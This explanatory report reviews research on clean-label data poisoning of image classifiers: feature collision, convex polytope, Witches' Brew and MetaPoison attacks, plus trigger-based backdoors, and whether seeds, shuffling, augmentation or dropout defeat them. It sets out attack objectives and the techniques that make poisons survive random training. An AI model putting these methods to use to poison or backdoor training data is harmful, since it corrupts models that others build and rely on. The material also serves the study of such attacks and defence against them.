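# Do dropout and other training randomness defeat data poisoning?

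## What is clean-label poisoning, and what in training is random?

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a clean-label attack, every altered example keeps a label that a human would call correct, so someone checking the dataset by eye has no reason to remove any of them. The attack works only if training responds to the altered examples in a particular way, but training is partly random. The starting weights, the order of the examples, the crops and flips of each image and (in some networks) the units that dropout switches off all differ from run to run. The attacker sees none of these random choices, and for some years it was unclear whether a poison made without knowing them could work. This matters in practice because almost everyone who trains a network already uses this randomness.

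Ordinary training randomness weakens many poisons but does not reliably defeat attacks designed to account for it. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues altered 1% of the training images for image classifiers. The attack succeeded every time when the victim (the party that trains on the poisoned data, or its model) used no random crops or flips, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim did. When the researchers simulated random crops and flips while making the poisons, success against victims that used them rose to 91.25%. Each figure is based on only ten targets, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. Dropout can also help attackers. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports that poisons worked better on unfamiliar networks when the attackers ran dropout while making them.

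### A bird that should come out as a dog

Suppose an attacker has a photo of a bird and wants a classifier to classify it as a dog. The classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, including birds and dogs. The attacker can alter 500 of the dog photos (a poison budget of 1%) and can change any pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 (the perturbation bound, written $\varepsilon_\infty$). The altered photos still look like dogs and are still labeled "dog". The victim trains on the whole set, finds the usual accuracy on held-out images and deploys the model. The model then classifies the attacker's unaltered bird photo as a dog.

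Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named clean-label attacks in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, which used this same pairing of a bird with altered dogs. An attacker who controlled the labels could much more easily add the bird photo itself to the training set, marked "dog", and let the network memorise it, but a human reviewer would catch the wrong label. In other settings the attacker has no control over the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus products label it.

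The bird attack is also targeted, which means the attacker wants to change the prediction on one chosen test example (the target) without affecting the others. This makes the attack hard to notice. NIST contrasts it with availability poisoning, which lowers performance overall and so shows up in routine accuracy checks.

A backdoor attack makes the model err whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Here the attacker might teach the model to answer "dog" for any picture with a small coloured square in the corner, and would then have to add the square to the bird photo at test time. Geiping and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the attacker needs access to the test image but does not have to pick the target in advance. A backdoor attack can also be clean-label, because "clean-label" describes the labels on the altered data, while "targeted" and "backdoor" describe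 which errors the attacker wants.

### The attacker's problem, without and with randomness

The attacker's choices reach the bird only through the victim's training. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ training images and its label, $\delta_i$ for the alteration to that image, $x_t$ for the bird and $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the label "dog". $F(x,\theta)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that is small when the output agrees with a label. For a single target, the problem that Geiping and colleagues set out is

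$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(\delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where no pixel of $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon_\infty$ in size for the images in the poison budget, and $\delta_i=0$ for all the others.

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds weights that fit the altered images to their correct labels and does not involve the bird. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, a low loss on the bird with the wrong label, given whatever weights the victim ends up with. Mathematicians call such a nested problem bilevel optimisation. Working attacks approximate the solution, because solving the problem exactly would mean tracing the effect of each pixel change through every step of training, which is infeasible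 for deep networks. The CIFAR-10 set-up in *Witches' Brew* has about 15,600 steps, from 40 passes through the data in batches of 128.

The formula also treats $\theta(\delta)$ as though the altered data settled the weights, and they don't. A deep network has a great many weight settings that fit its training data about equally well, and chance decides which of them a run reaches. Let $s$ stand for all the random draws of one run together (loosely, its seed), and let $\theta(\delta,s)$ be the weights that training on the altered data produces under those draws. The attacker has to fix $\delta$ before anyone draws $s$, so the best available goal is an average:

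$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(\delta,s)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big].$$

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) describe the attacker's goal against a freshly initialised victim model as an expectation over the starting weights and the random path that training takes from them.

Keeping $s$ secret may not protect the victim, because the attacker can estimate that expectation without knowing $s$. Most people use the same few initialisers, shuffles and crops from public software, so the attacker usually has a fair idea of how the victim will draw $s$. The attacker can then draw other seeds, train surrogate models (stand-ins for the unseen victim) with them, and search for alterations that work under most of them. A secret seed defeats a poison that fits one particular run, but not one that lowers the bird's loss under nearly every seed. Only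 experiments can settle whether such a poison exists within the budget and the bound.

The seed can determine whether an individual attack succeeds. Huang and colleagues trained 300 victim models on the same 500 altered dog photos, with the same target bird, and changed only the seed. Roughly half of the models classified the bird as a dog. They made five more poison sets in the same way and got almost the same split each time.

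### What varies, and when

The first random draw happens once per run, before training starts, when the program sets the network's weights to random numbers. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), for example, describes drawing them from a bell curve whose width depends on how many inputs each layer has. The starting weights matter to the attacker because the way an image changes the weights (its gradient) depends on their current values, so the same altered dog photo pushes two differently initialised networks in different directions.

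Batch order is usually random too. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, in which each step processes a small batch of images, and the victim typically reshuffles the dataset at the start of every epoch, or full pass through the data. Shuffling changes which images the algorithm averages together at each step, and therefore which batches contain poisons. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none.

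Data augmentation randomly changes each image every time the program loads it. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues used a standard recipe that flips the image left to right with probability one half, pads it with four black pixels on each side, and cuts out a random window of the original size. This gives 162 possible versions of each image. Since a poison is a pattern of small pixel changes, shifting or mirroring it seems likely to spoil it.

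Dropout acts inside the network. At each training step it switches off randomly chosen units and rescales the others. If a unit would have put out the value $h_j$, then with drop probability $p$ it puts out

$$\tilde h_j=\frac{m_j}{1-p}\,h_j,\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the unit's expected output at $h_j$, because the unit is on a fraction $1-p$ of the time, at $1/(1-p)$ times its usual strength. At $p=0.5$, each surviving unit's output doubles, and the standard deviation of the noise equals the size of the unit's usual output. The list of zeros and ones is called the dropout mask. The *Dropout* module in PyTorch, a widely used software library, follows this definition. It draws a new mask on every forward pass during training and does nothing after training, so the finished model's answer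 on the bird involves no dropout noise.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) use $p$ for the probability of *keeping* a unit. They also scale the weights down after training, whereas the formula above scales up the remaining units during training. The two methods are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted suitably. They describe a network with $n$ units as a family of $2^n$ thinned networks with shared weights, and each presentation of a training image updates one randomly chosen member. Over 40 epochs, an altered dog image therefore updates 40 randomly chosen members, and each time its gradient flows only through the units that are on.

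Some randomness remains even after a victim fixes every seed. Some routines on graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies, so the rounding errors vary too. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* notes that users of one library of such routines cannot seed this behaviour. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

The evidence suggests that knowing any one of these sources of randomness would help an attacker little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared thousands of runs in which everything varied with runs in which only the starting weights did. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160% in the first case and 0.158% in the second. In shorter trainings, two runs that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight disagreed on about 7% of their predictions.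 For an image generator, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that varying the starting weights alone reproduced 67% of the full run-to-run spread in a quality score, and varying the data order alone reproduced 51%, so the effects of these sources overlap. These measurements were made on clean data and are mostly of overall scores. They show that an outsider cannot predict the victim's exact weights, but they don't show that randomness protects a particular target image from a poison built to work on average.

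### From scratch, fine-tuning, last layer only

How much of this randomness the attacker faces depends on where the victim starts.

Training from scratch means training all weights from random starting values. Every source of randomness above applies, and the network learns even its most basic visual features from the poisoned data.

Fine-tuning all layers starts from a pretrained model and updates every weight. If the pretrained weights are public, as they often are, the attacker can start from the same weights as the victim. Batch order, augmentation, dropout and the starting weights of any new output layer are still random.

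Retraining only the last layer keeps everything below it frozen. The frozen part turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and an attacker with a copy can compute exactly the features that the victim will use. Early clean-label attacks exploited this by making a poison's features match the target's, a method called feature collision. The remaining randomness comes mainly from the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Both can matter when the other layers are also trained. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied them separately in such models and found that each produced nearly as much spread in performance as both together. With the lower layers frozen, though, fitting the last layer is a convex problem, without the separate local minima that can lead two runs of a deep network to very different solutions.

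Some terms in this literature are misleading. Shafahi and colleagues use "end-to-end training" for updating all layers of a pretrained model. This report calls that fine-tuning, and the results provide little evidence about a victim who trains from random weights.

### What a success rate averages over

A trial counts as a success only if the victim gives the target the attacker's chosen label. If the victim labels a bird as a frog when the attacker chose a different label, the trial is a failure, even though the attack has evidently done some damage. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed. Trials can differ in the target, the poison set and the victim's seed.

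Huang and colleagues took ten target birds, made one poison set for each and trained six victims per set, for 60 trials. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases, each with its own target, pair of classes and images to alter, and trained eight victims per case on CIFAR-10. They trained only one victim per case on ImageNet, because it has over a million images and each run takes a lot of compute, so those results can't distinguish an unlucky seed from a difficult target.

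An attack's average success rate is not enough to determine whether randomness in training protects the victim. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time. It might succeed on half the targets under every seed and never on the others, in which case the victim's random draws protect nobody. Or every poison set might work under half the seeds, in which case the draws do offer protection, at least against that attack.

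Actual results are a mixture, but closer to the first pattern. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of 100 plane photos and nine wrong labels. For each attack, they trained eight victim models from scratch, each with a different random seed. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded under all eight seeds, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

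Eight trials is a small sample. A poison set that works under 90% of seeds will score eight out of eight about 43% of the time, so some of the sets with perfect scores would probably fail under some other seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends letting as many sources of randomness vary as possible when estimating how well a method performs. For a poison, that means testing one fixed set on many victim models, with new starting weights, shuffles, crops and dropout masks for each.

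## Why was it unclear whether clean-label poisons survive random training?

By 2019, attackers could make a model misclassify a chosen picture by altering a few correctly labelled training images, but only if the model had already learned its features from clean data. Nobody had shown that such an attack works on a network trained from random weights. There were sensible arguments that it would work and that it would fail, and the experiments of the time could not settle the question because they held fixed most of what varies in ordinary training.

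### Tracing training backwards

To improve a poison, an attacker needs to know how a small change to it would alter the weights that the victim ends up with. Write $x_p$ for the poison, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $J$ for whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the model's loss on held-out examples. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_p}=\Big(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_p}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta}J .$$

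The factor $\nabla_{\theta}J$ is easy to compute, but $\partial\theta/\partial x_p$, the effect of the poison on the trained weights, is hard. For simple learners such as logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, attackers had calculated it from equations that hold when training reaches an exact minimum. Deep network training usually stops before reaching one. The direct calculation also needs a table whose size is the square of the number of weights, or about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 weights.

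Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided both problems. They trained the model for a limited number of steps, then ran the updates in reverse, recovering each earlier set of weights from the later one and adding up the poison's influence at each step. This made it feasible to attack every layer of a deep network at once. They mostly aimed to raise the overall error rate. Their poisons started as copies of training examples with changed labels, so the attacks were not clean-label.

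The results for neural networks were mixed. On a spam-filtering task, poisons making up 15% of the training data pushed the error of two linear classifiers up to 30%, and that of a small neural network up to 25%. On a malware task, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. The researchers then attacked a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) with more than 450,000 weights, trained to tell apart handwritten 1s, 5s and 6s. They added ten poisons to 1,000 training images. Over five splits of the data, the network's error barely rose, while that of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions.

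Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", at least in this simple case, but said their main limitation was that they had not tested deep networks thoroughly. Later papers described the work less carefully. Huang and colleagues cite it as concluding that neural networks are more resilient than other learners, while Shafahi and colleagues list it among a few studies that had shown deep networks to "fail catastrophically".

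The digit experiment doesn't show whether the convolutional network resisted poisoning or the attack was weak. Running one training backwards gives the poison's effect on that run only, so a poison improved this way may depend on details, such as the starting weights, that another run wouldn't share. Huang and colleagues later ran into this problem when they made poisons on a single surrogate network. The poisons fitted that network's current weights and failed to influence newly initialised networks. Huang and colleagues also point out that numerical errors grow as an attacker traces more steps. The small effect on the convolutional network could therefore mean that good poisons exist but are hard to find.

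### Feature collision with frozen layers

Shafahi and colleagues avoided the problem of tracing training altogether. Their method, feature collision, needs only a copy of a trained network. Let $f(x)$ be the features that the network computes for image $x$, meaning the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The attacker picks a target $x_t$ and a base image $x_b$ from the class that the target should end up in, and looks for

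$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2 .$$

Minimising the first term gives the poison nearly the same features as the target. Minimising the second keeps its pixels close to the base image's, so a person still gives it the base image's label. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms can be small at once because a small change in pixels can greatly change a deep network's features.

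Suppose the target is a fish and the base image is a dog. The victim keeps $f$ frozen and trains only the last layer, which is a linear classifier. Write $g(z)=w\cdot z+c$ for its score for "dog" minus its score for "fish" on features $z$. Then

$$g\big(f(x_t)\big)\ \ge\ g\big(f(x_p)\big)-\|w\|\,\|f(x_t)-f(x_p)\| .$$

The poison is labeled "dog", so training pushes $g(f(x_p))$ above zero. If the poison's features lie further inside the dog region than their distance from the fish's features, the model also classifies the fish as a dog. The inequality holds for any $w$, so the last layer's random starting values don't matter as long as training places the poison far enough inside the dog region.

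The experiment matched this reasoning. Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a large image network trained on ImageNet, and retrained its last layer to separate dogs from fish, using 900 clean images of each and a single poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, starting the last layer from random values. The attack succeeded every time, so the true failure rate in this setting is probably below about 0.3%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poison lowered test accuracy by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

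A single poison among 1,801 images could have this effect because the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than there were training images. It could therefore fit every image, including one dog with the features of a fish. Fitting the poison meant turning the decision boundary, the surface in feature space that separates dogs from fish, by 23 degrees on average. Training could reliably find this boundary because fitting the last layer is a convex problem.

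### What changes when every layer can learn

The inequality assumes that $f$ stays the same. If the victim updates all layers, the classification depends on the new network's features, but the attacker matched the old network's.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They altered one frog image so that its features matched those of a target airplane, added it to the training data and continued training all layers. The attack failed. Retraining moved the frog back among the other frogs in feature space, while the airplane stayed among the airplanes and the decision boundary hardly moved.

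Their explanation is that the poison exploits flaws in the network's early layers, which respond too strongly to a faint pattern of pixel changes. If those layers are frozen, training can't repair the flaws, so the last layer has to work around them. But a network that can change its early layers learns to ignore the pattern, which removes the similarity the attacker created. This is an easy way to fit the poison's label, because the poison looks like a frog in every other respect.

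To make the similarity harder to remove, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before altering it:

$$x_b\leftarrow \gamma\,x_t+(1-\gamma)\,x_b,\qquad \gamma=0.3 .$$

They also used about 50 poisons, each from a different base image. The network would then have to find features that distinguish the target from 50 varied images that each contain part of it. With birds as targets and dogs as poisons, about 60% of attacks succeeded. The decision boundary again hardly moved, but this time the poisons pulled the target's features across it. In tests on an individual target, the attack failed when the researchers left out the overlay, the feature matching or the variety of base images.

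The 60% figure comes from 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The overlay also makes "clean-label" a loose description of the attack. Shafahi and colleagues judged a 30% overlay often hard to recognise and a 50% overlay noticeable. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) recreated the attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, and one of their altered cats was unrecognisable.

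More importantly for training from scratch, the victim began with the same weights that the attacker had used to make the poisons. These weights had already been trained for 200 epochs, and the victim trained them for only 10 more at a very low learning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the retraining data were the original training data with the poisons put in. The network already classified all of its original training images correctly, so it had little left to learn except the poisons. A randomly initialised network has to learn everything else at the same time. The network's listed layers include no dropout, and Schwarzschild and colleagues report that the original tests used no data augmentation either.

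The attack did have to work without knowledge of the batch order. Shafahi and colleagues contrast it with another 2018 attack, by Octavian Suciu and colleagues, which needed poisons to fill at least 12.5% of every batch. An outsider cannot arrange that. At the victim's batch size of 128, fifty poisons shuffled among 50,000 images would appear in only about one batch in eight, yet most of the attacks still succeeded.

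A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS doubted that Shafahi and colleagues' comparison between frozen and trainable layers showed much, because the two experiments used different networks and different datasets. The reviewer asked for a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 and, after the researchers replied, still called the evidence weak and the claims too speculative. The objection is fair about the size of the difference, but it is weaker against the explanation, because the researchers saw the poison's features return to the frog region during retraining.

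### Surrounding the target

A poison made by feature collision has another weakness, even if the victim's layers are frozen. Two networks trained separately compute different features, so a poison that matches the target in one may be far from it in the other. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* proposes a looser requirement, that the target's features lie inside the shape whose corners are the features of several poisons (a convex polytope).

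This is enough to decide the target's class. If the target is inside, its features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, $f(x_t)=\sum_j c_j f(x_p^{(j)})$, with weights $c_j$ that are not negative and add up to one. A linear classifier's lead for one class over another, $g$, then averages in the same way:

$$g\big(f(x_t)\big)=\sum_{j} c_j\, g\big(f(x_p^{(j)})\big).$$

If the classifier puts every poison in the class "ship", each term with a positive weight is positive, and so is the sum. The paper also proves the converse. If the target is outside the poisons' convex hull, some linear classifier labels both the poisons and the target correctly. So for a fixed set of features that places the target inside the hull, the attack works on any final layer that fits the poisons, regardless of its random seed.

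The attacker doesn't know the victim's features, so the objective adds up the shortfall over $m$ surrogate networks with features $f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(m)}$:

$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\},\,\{c^{(i)}\}}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j}c^{(i)}_j f^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\big\|^2},$$

where no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon_\infty$ and the weights $c^{(i)}_j$ may differ from one surrogate to the next. Because of this freedom, the target can sit in a different part of the polytope in each network. If the surrogates are varied enough, there is a reasonable chance that it will also be inside, or close by, in a network that the attacker has never seen.

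The researchers pretrained their victim networks on 48,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, using different random seeds from the surrogates. They then retrained each victim on 500 other images, including 50 ships, five of them poisons, and checked whether it classified a particular frog as a ship. They repeated this for 50 frogs. When only the last layer was retrained, their attack's success rate was close to 50% or higher for most victims, while feature collision's never exceeded 50%. Each pixel value could change by up to 25.5 out of 255, about three times the bound of 8 in the example of the bird and the altered dogs.

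This was evidence that unknown starting weights alone do not protect a victim. The victims had learned their features from random starts that the attacker could not see, and the poisons often worked anyway. But the victims had learned those features from clean data before the poisons were added, so the poisons could not cause the kind of correction that had defeated the single altered frog.

With all layers trainable, the same poisons almost never worked. They failed on every target against ResNet50 victims, even though the attacker had ResNet50 surrogates. A revised objective made the poisons surround the target in several layers at once. Success then rose above 60% for every network type among the surrogates, but GoogLeNet, which was not among them and had a rather different design, remained difficult to attack. These victims also started from clean pretrained weights, and training adjusted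 them slightly on 500 images.

The experiments did not test whether the poisons work on victims trained with dropout. The surrogates had dropout rates of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and the attacker kept dropout on while making the poisons, but according to the paper, the evaluated victims "were not trained with Dropout". The attack is based on the assumption that the victim overfits, and the researchers chose retraining settings that made it fit all 500 images. Engineers use dropout to reduce overfitting, so it might leave the poisons with too little influence. But a victim with dropout would also resemble the attacker's surrogates more closely, which might make it easier to poison.

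### Why either result seemed plausible

Randomness could plausibly protect a network trained from scratch against feature collision, because the attacker tunes faint pixel changes to a particular set of features. A new random start leads to different features, and the network learns them with the poisons already in its training data, so it may never develop the flaw the attacker was relying on. Huang and colleagues later tested feature-collision poisons on networks trained from scratch, using altered dog images as poisons and bird images as targets. None of the attacks succeeded at any poison budget.

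That result counts against feature collision, but it doesn't show that random training removes poisons in general. A mislabelled copy of the target is a counterexample. Shafahi and colleagues note that the network would overfit to the copy and so misclassify the target. This should happen under nearly any seed.

Experiments had already come close to confirming it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes an attack on face recognition in which the attacker adds slight random noise to copies of one photo and labels them all as a different person. Five copies were enough to make the model mistake new noisy versions of the photo for that person. The attacker knew neither the model's architecture nor its training data. The researchers tested the attack on DeepID, a face recognition network they trained from scratch, and explained its success by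 the capacity of deep networks to fit their training data.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different steps. For an attack to work, the victim has to fit the poisons, and fitting them has to make it misclassify the target. Random training does little to prevent the first step, since most seeds lead to a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly. If the poison is a mislabelled copy of the target, fitting it is the same as misclassifying the target. But a network can fit a clean-label poison and still classify the target correctly, calling the altered dog a dog and the bird a bird. When the features are frozen, the geometry of a linear classifier links fitting the poison to misclassifying the target. Once the features can change, that link is no longer guaranteed, and the disagreement was about how often it would still hold.

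The overlay experiments fall between these cases. At $\gamma=1$ the poison would be the target with a wrong label, and would survive almost any seed. At $\gamma=0$ the poison contains no visible part of the target, and the attack relies entirely on how the network computes its features. Shafahi and colleagues found that success fell when they reduced the overlay from 30% to 20%. This suggests poisons become less reliable as they share less with the target, but they tested only a victim with known starting weights.

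There was also reason to think that some poisons could work without an overlay, even on features learned from a new random start. Images altered to fool one trained network often fool another trained on similar data, so separately trained networks must share some flaws. The convex polytope paper relies on this finding to argue that small changes could move a poison's features close to the target's in many networks at once. If these shared flaws come from the data, a new seed would not remove them. However, an image that fools a finished network only has to work on fixed weights, whereas a poison is trained on and so changes the weights it is meant to exploit.

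### Clean-label backdoors had worked from scratch

One kind of clean-label attack had already succeeded against networks trained from random weights. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on correctly labelled images that carried a small trigger in one corner. But when they added only the trigger, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even with the trigger on a quarter of a class's images. The network could recognise those images from their ordinary content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

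The researchers therefore made the images harder for a network to recognise before adding the trigger. They used a separately trained model to find changes that hid the usual signs of the class but left the correct label clear to a person. The victim's model then had to rely on the trigger to fit these images. The attack's success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once they carry the trigger. With 75 altered images, 0.15% of the training set, this rate exceeded 50% for half the classes.

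Turner and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring the loss on the altered images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as for clean images, or lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network had learned to depend on the trigger. The attack also worked, though less well, when the changes came from a model with a different architecture and different training images.

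They also tested one source of randomness, augmenting the training images with random crops and flips. This made the trigger almost useless when it was in a single corner, presumably because it was often moved or cut off. When they put the trigger in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip left the pattern unchanged, augmentation increased the success rate. They suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, which makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger. They don't mention dropout in their description of the training set-up.

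Huang and colleagues' statement that no earlier clean-label attack had worked on networks trained from scratch is therefore true only of attacks without a trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared how researchers had originally tested four attacks, and likewise found that only Turner and colleagues' attack had been tested on networks trained from scratch. Researchers had tested feature collision and the convex polytope attack only on pretrained networks.

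A trigger makes the attacker's problem easier because the same pattern appears in the poisons and in the test image. The victim can learn that pattern from any random start, so the attacker doesn't need to predict which other features it will learn. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry argue in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of their paper, that the learned association only has to be strong enough to outweigh the image's ordinary content. In a targeted attack, the bird photo is unaltered and shares no added pattern with the altered dogs. The poisons can affect how the photo is classified only through features that the victim learns after the poisons are made. Nobody had shown that such an attack could work from random weights until Huang and colleagues did so in 2020.

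## Can poisons work when the initial weights and batch order are unknown?

Poisons can work under these conditions, at least against small image classifiers. Huang and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained new networks on the result. They drew the networks' random starting weights and batch orders only after finishing the poisons. Depending on the type of network and the classes involved, 40% to 90% of these networks gave a chosen test image the wrong label the researchers had picked. Feature collision never worked in the same test.

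The MetaPoison method averages over seeds. For some target images, whether the attack works still depends on the victim's seed, which raises the question of whether a victim could defend against it by training several models and letting them vote.

### Looking two steps ahead

The victim models trained for 200 epochs in batches of 125, a total of 80,000 steps. Huang and colleagues judged it intractable to trace a poison's effect through every step, because a record of them all would not fit in any computer's memory and the gradients would probably vanish or explode.

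MetaPoison traces the effect through only two steps. Take a surrogate at some point in its training, with weights $\theta_0$. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\delta;\theta)$ for its loss on training data that include the altered images, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. Two ordinary training steps give

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\delta;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\delta;\theta_1).$$

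The attacker then calculates how small changes to $\delta$ would affect $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$, the loss on the target bird with the label "dog", and adjusts $\delta$ to reduce this loss. The loss is negative when the network classifies the bird as a dog and positive otherwise.

A single step is enough to see why this can work. To first order,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0)-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\delta;\theta_0).$$

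The loss on the bird falls fastest when the two gradients point the same way. So the attacker is looking for altered dogs with a particular property: learning to call them dogs changes the weights in much the same way as learning to call the bird a dog. (Gradient matching, a later attack, aims for this alignment directly.)

The poisons push the model only slightly at each training step. In a test with altered frogs and a target airplane, the researchers' adjustments lowered the average loss after two steps from about 9 to about 4, where it stayed. That was never enough to make the average surrogate misclassify the airplane after two steps. But a victim trains for tens of thousands of steps, and the pushes add up. The researchers saved the poisons at several points and trained 20 victims on each version. Later versions worked better, even after the two-step loss had stopped falling.

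Looking more than two training steps ahead made little difference. One step gave weaker poisons, two to nine steps all worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. This puzzled some NeurIPS reviewers of Huang and colleagues' paper, since tracing more steps should give a more accurate gradient. One reviewer came to think that the short look-ahead, together with the randomisation, helps the poisons generalise. That is plausible, because a poison traced through one full run may depend on that run's seed.

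Tracing a whole training run is now feasible. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does it for a CIFAR-10 network that trains for 12 epochs, and starts every round of adjustments to the poisons from new random weights and a new shuffle. Replacing 1,000 of the 40,000 training images with poisons lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The network had been modified to make the calculation easier, but the same poisons also lowered the accuracy of an unmodified network from 92.8% to 82.6%. This is not a clean-label result, because the poisons could have any pixel values and any labels, and they were designed to lower overall accuracy. Still, it suggests that poisons made by tracing full runs can work on more than one seed if the attacker keeps changing the seed while making them.

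### Averaging over seeds and stages of training

Poisons made on a single surrogate had failed on newly initialised networks, so Huang and colleagues needed poisons that would work from new starting weights and at every stage of training.

MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages, the first after one epoch of training, the second after two, and so on. The attacker lowers their average loss on the bird:

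$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta_2^{(m)}(\delta)\big),$$

where $\theta_2^{(m)}(\delta)$ are the weights of surrogate $m$ after its two look-ahead steps. After each adjustment, every surrogate trains for one more epoch. A surrogate that reaches the end of the range starts again from new random weights.

This average approximates the expectation over seeds. The surrogates' different starting weights are a sample of what the victim might draw, and each restart adds to that sample. Over the usual 60 rounds, 24 surrogates that restart about every 25 epochs would go through roughly 80 sets of starting weights. The surrogates also shuffle their data, so the average covers different batch orders too. Because the poisons are scattered among the batches and each appears once per epoch, the attacker collects the adjustments over a whole epoch and then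 applies them together.

The average is still only a rough substitute for the loss at the end of the victim's training, which is what the attacker cares about. The surrogates cover only about the first 24 of the victim's 200 epochs. The early epochs probably matter most, because the victims fitted their training images almost perfectly after about 50 epochs, but only tests on real victims could show whether poisons made this way would still work at the end of training.

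### Results on networks trained from scratch

The main experiments used two pairs of classes, altered dog images with a target bird image and altered frog images with a target airplane image. For each pair, the researchers tested ten targets with six victims each. They repeated this for the six-layer convolutional network ConvNetBN and the deeper VGG13 and ResNet20. Each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255, on top of a slight recolouring of the whole image, so the total change could slightly exceed 8.

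When the training data included 500 altered dog images, ResNet20 models classified the target bird as a dog 72% of the time. The success rate dropped most steeply as the share of altered training images fell from 1% to 0.1%, but some attacks still worked with five altered images, and occasionally with one. The poisons hardly affected accuracy on other images except when 10% of the training images were altered. The researchers also tested all 100 pairs of poison class and target class, using a tenth of the data and altering 10% of it, and found that poisoning could work for every pair.

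The attacker knew a lot in these tests, including the victim's architecture, its learning rate and the rest of the training data. One reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper called knowledge of the entire training set unrealistic. The main thing the attacker didn't know was the seed, so the experiments are a fairly clean test of whether poisons work when the initial weights and batch order are unknown. They don't separate the effects of the two, because both changed from victim to victim.

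The attack needs more altered images when the attacker doesn't know the starting weights. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network whose weights the attacker had, about 25 altered images were enough for 100% success. When the victim trained from scratch, even 500 usually gave a lower success rate. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuning poisons also carried a faint overlay of the target and the pretrained network had little else left to learn.

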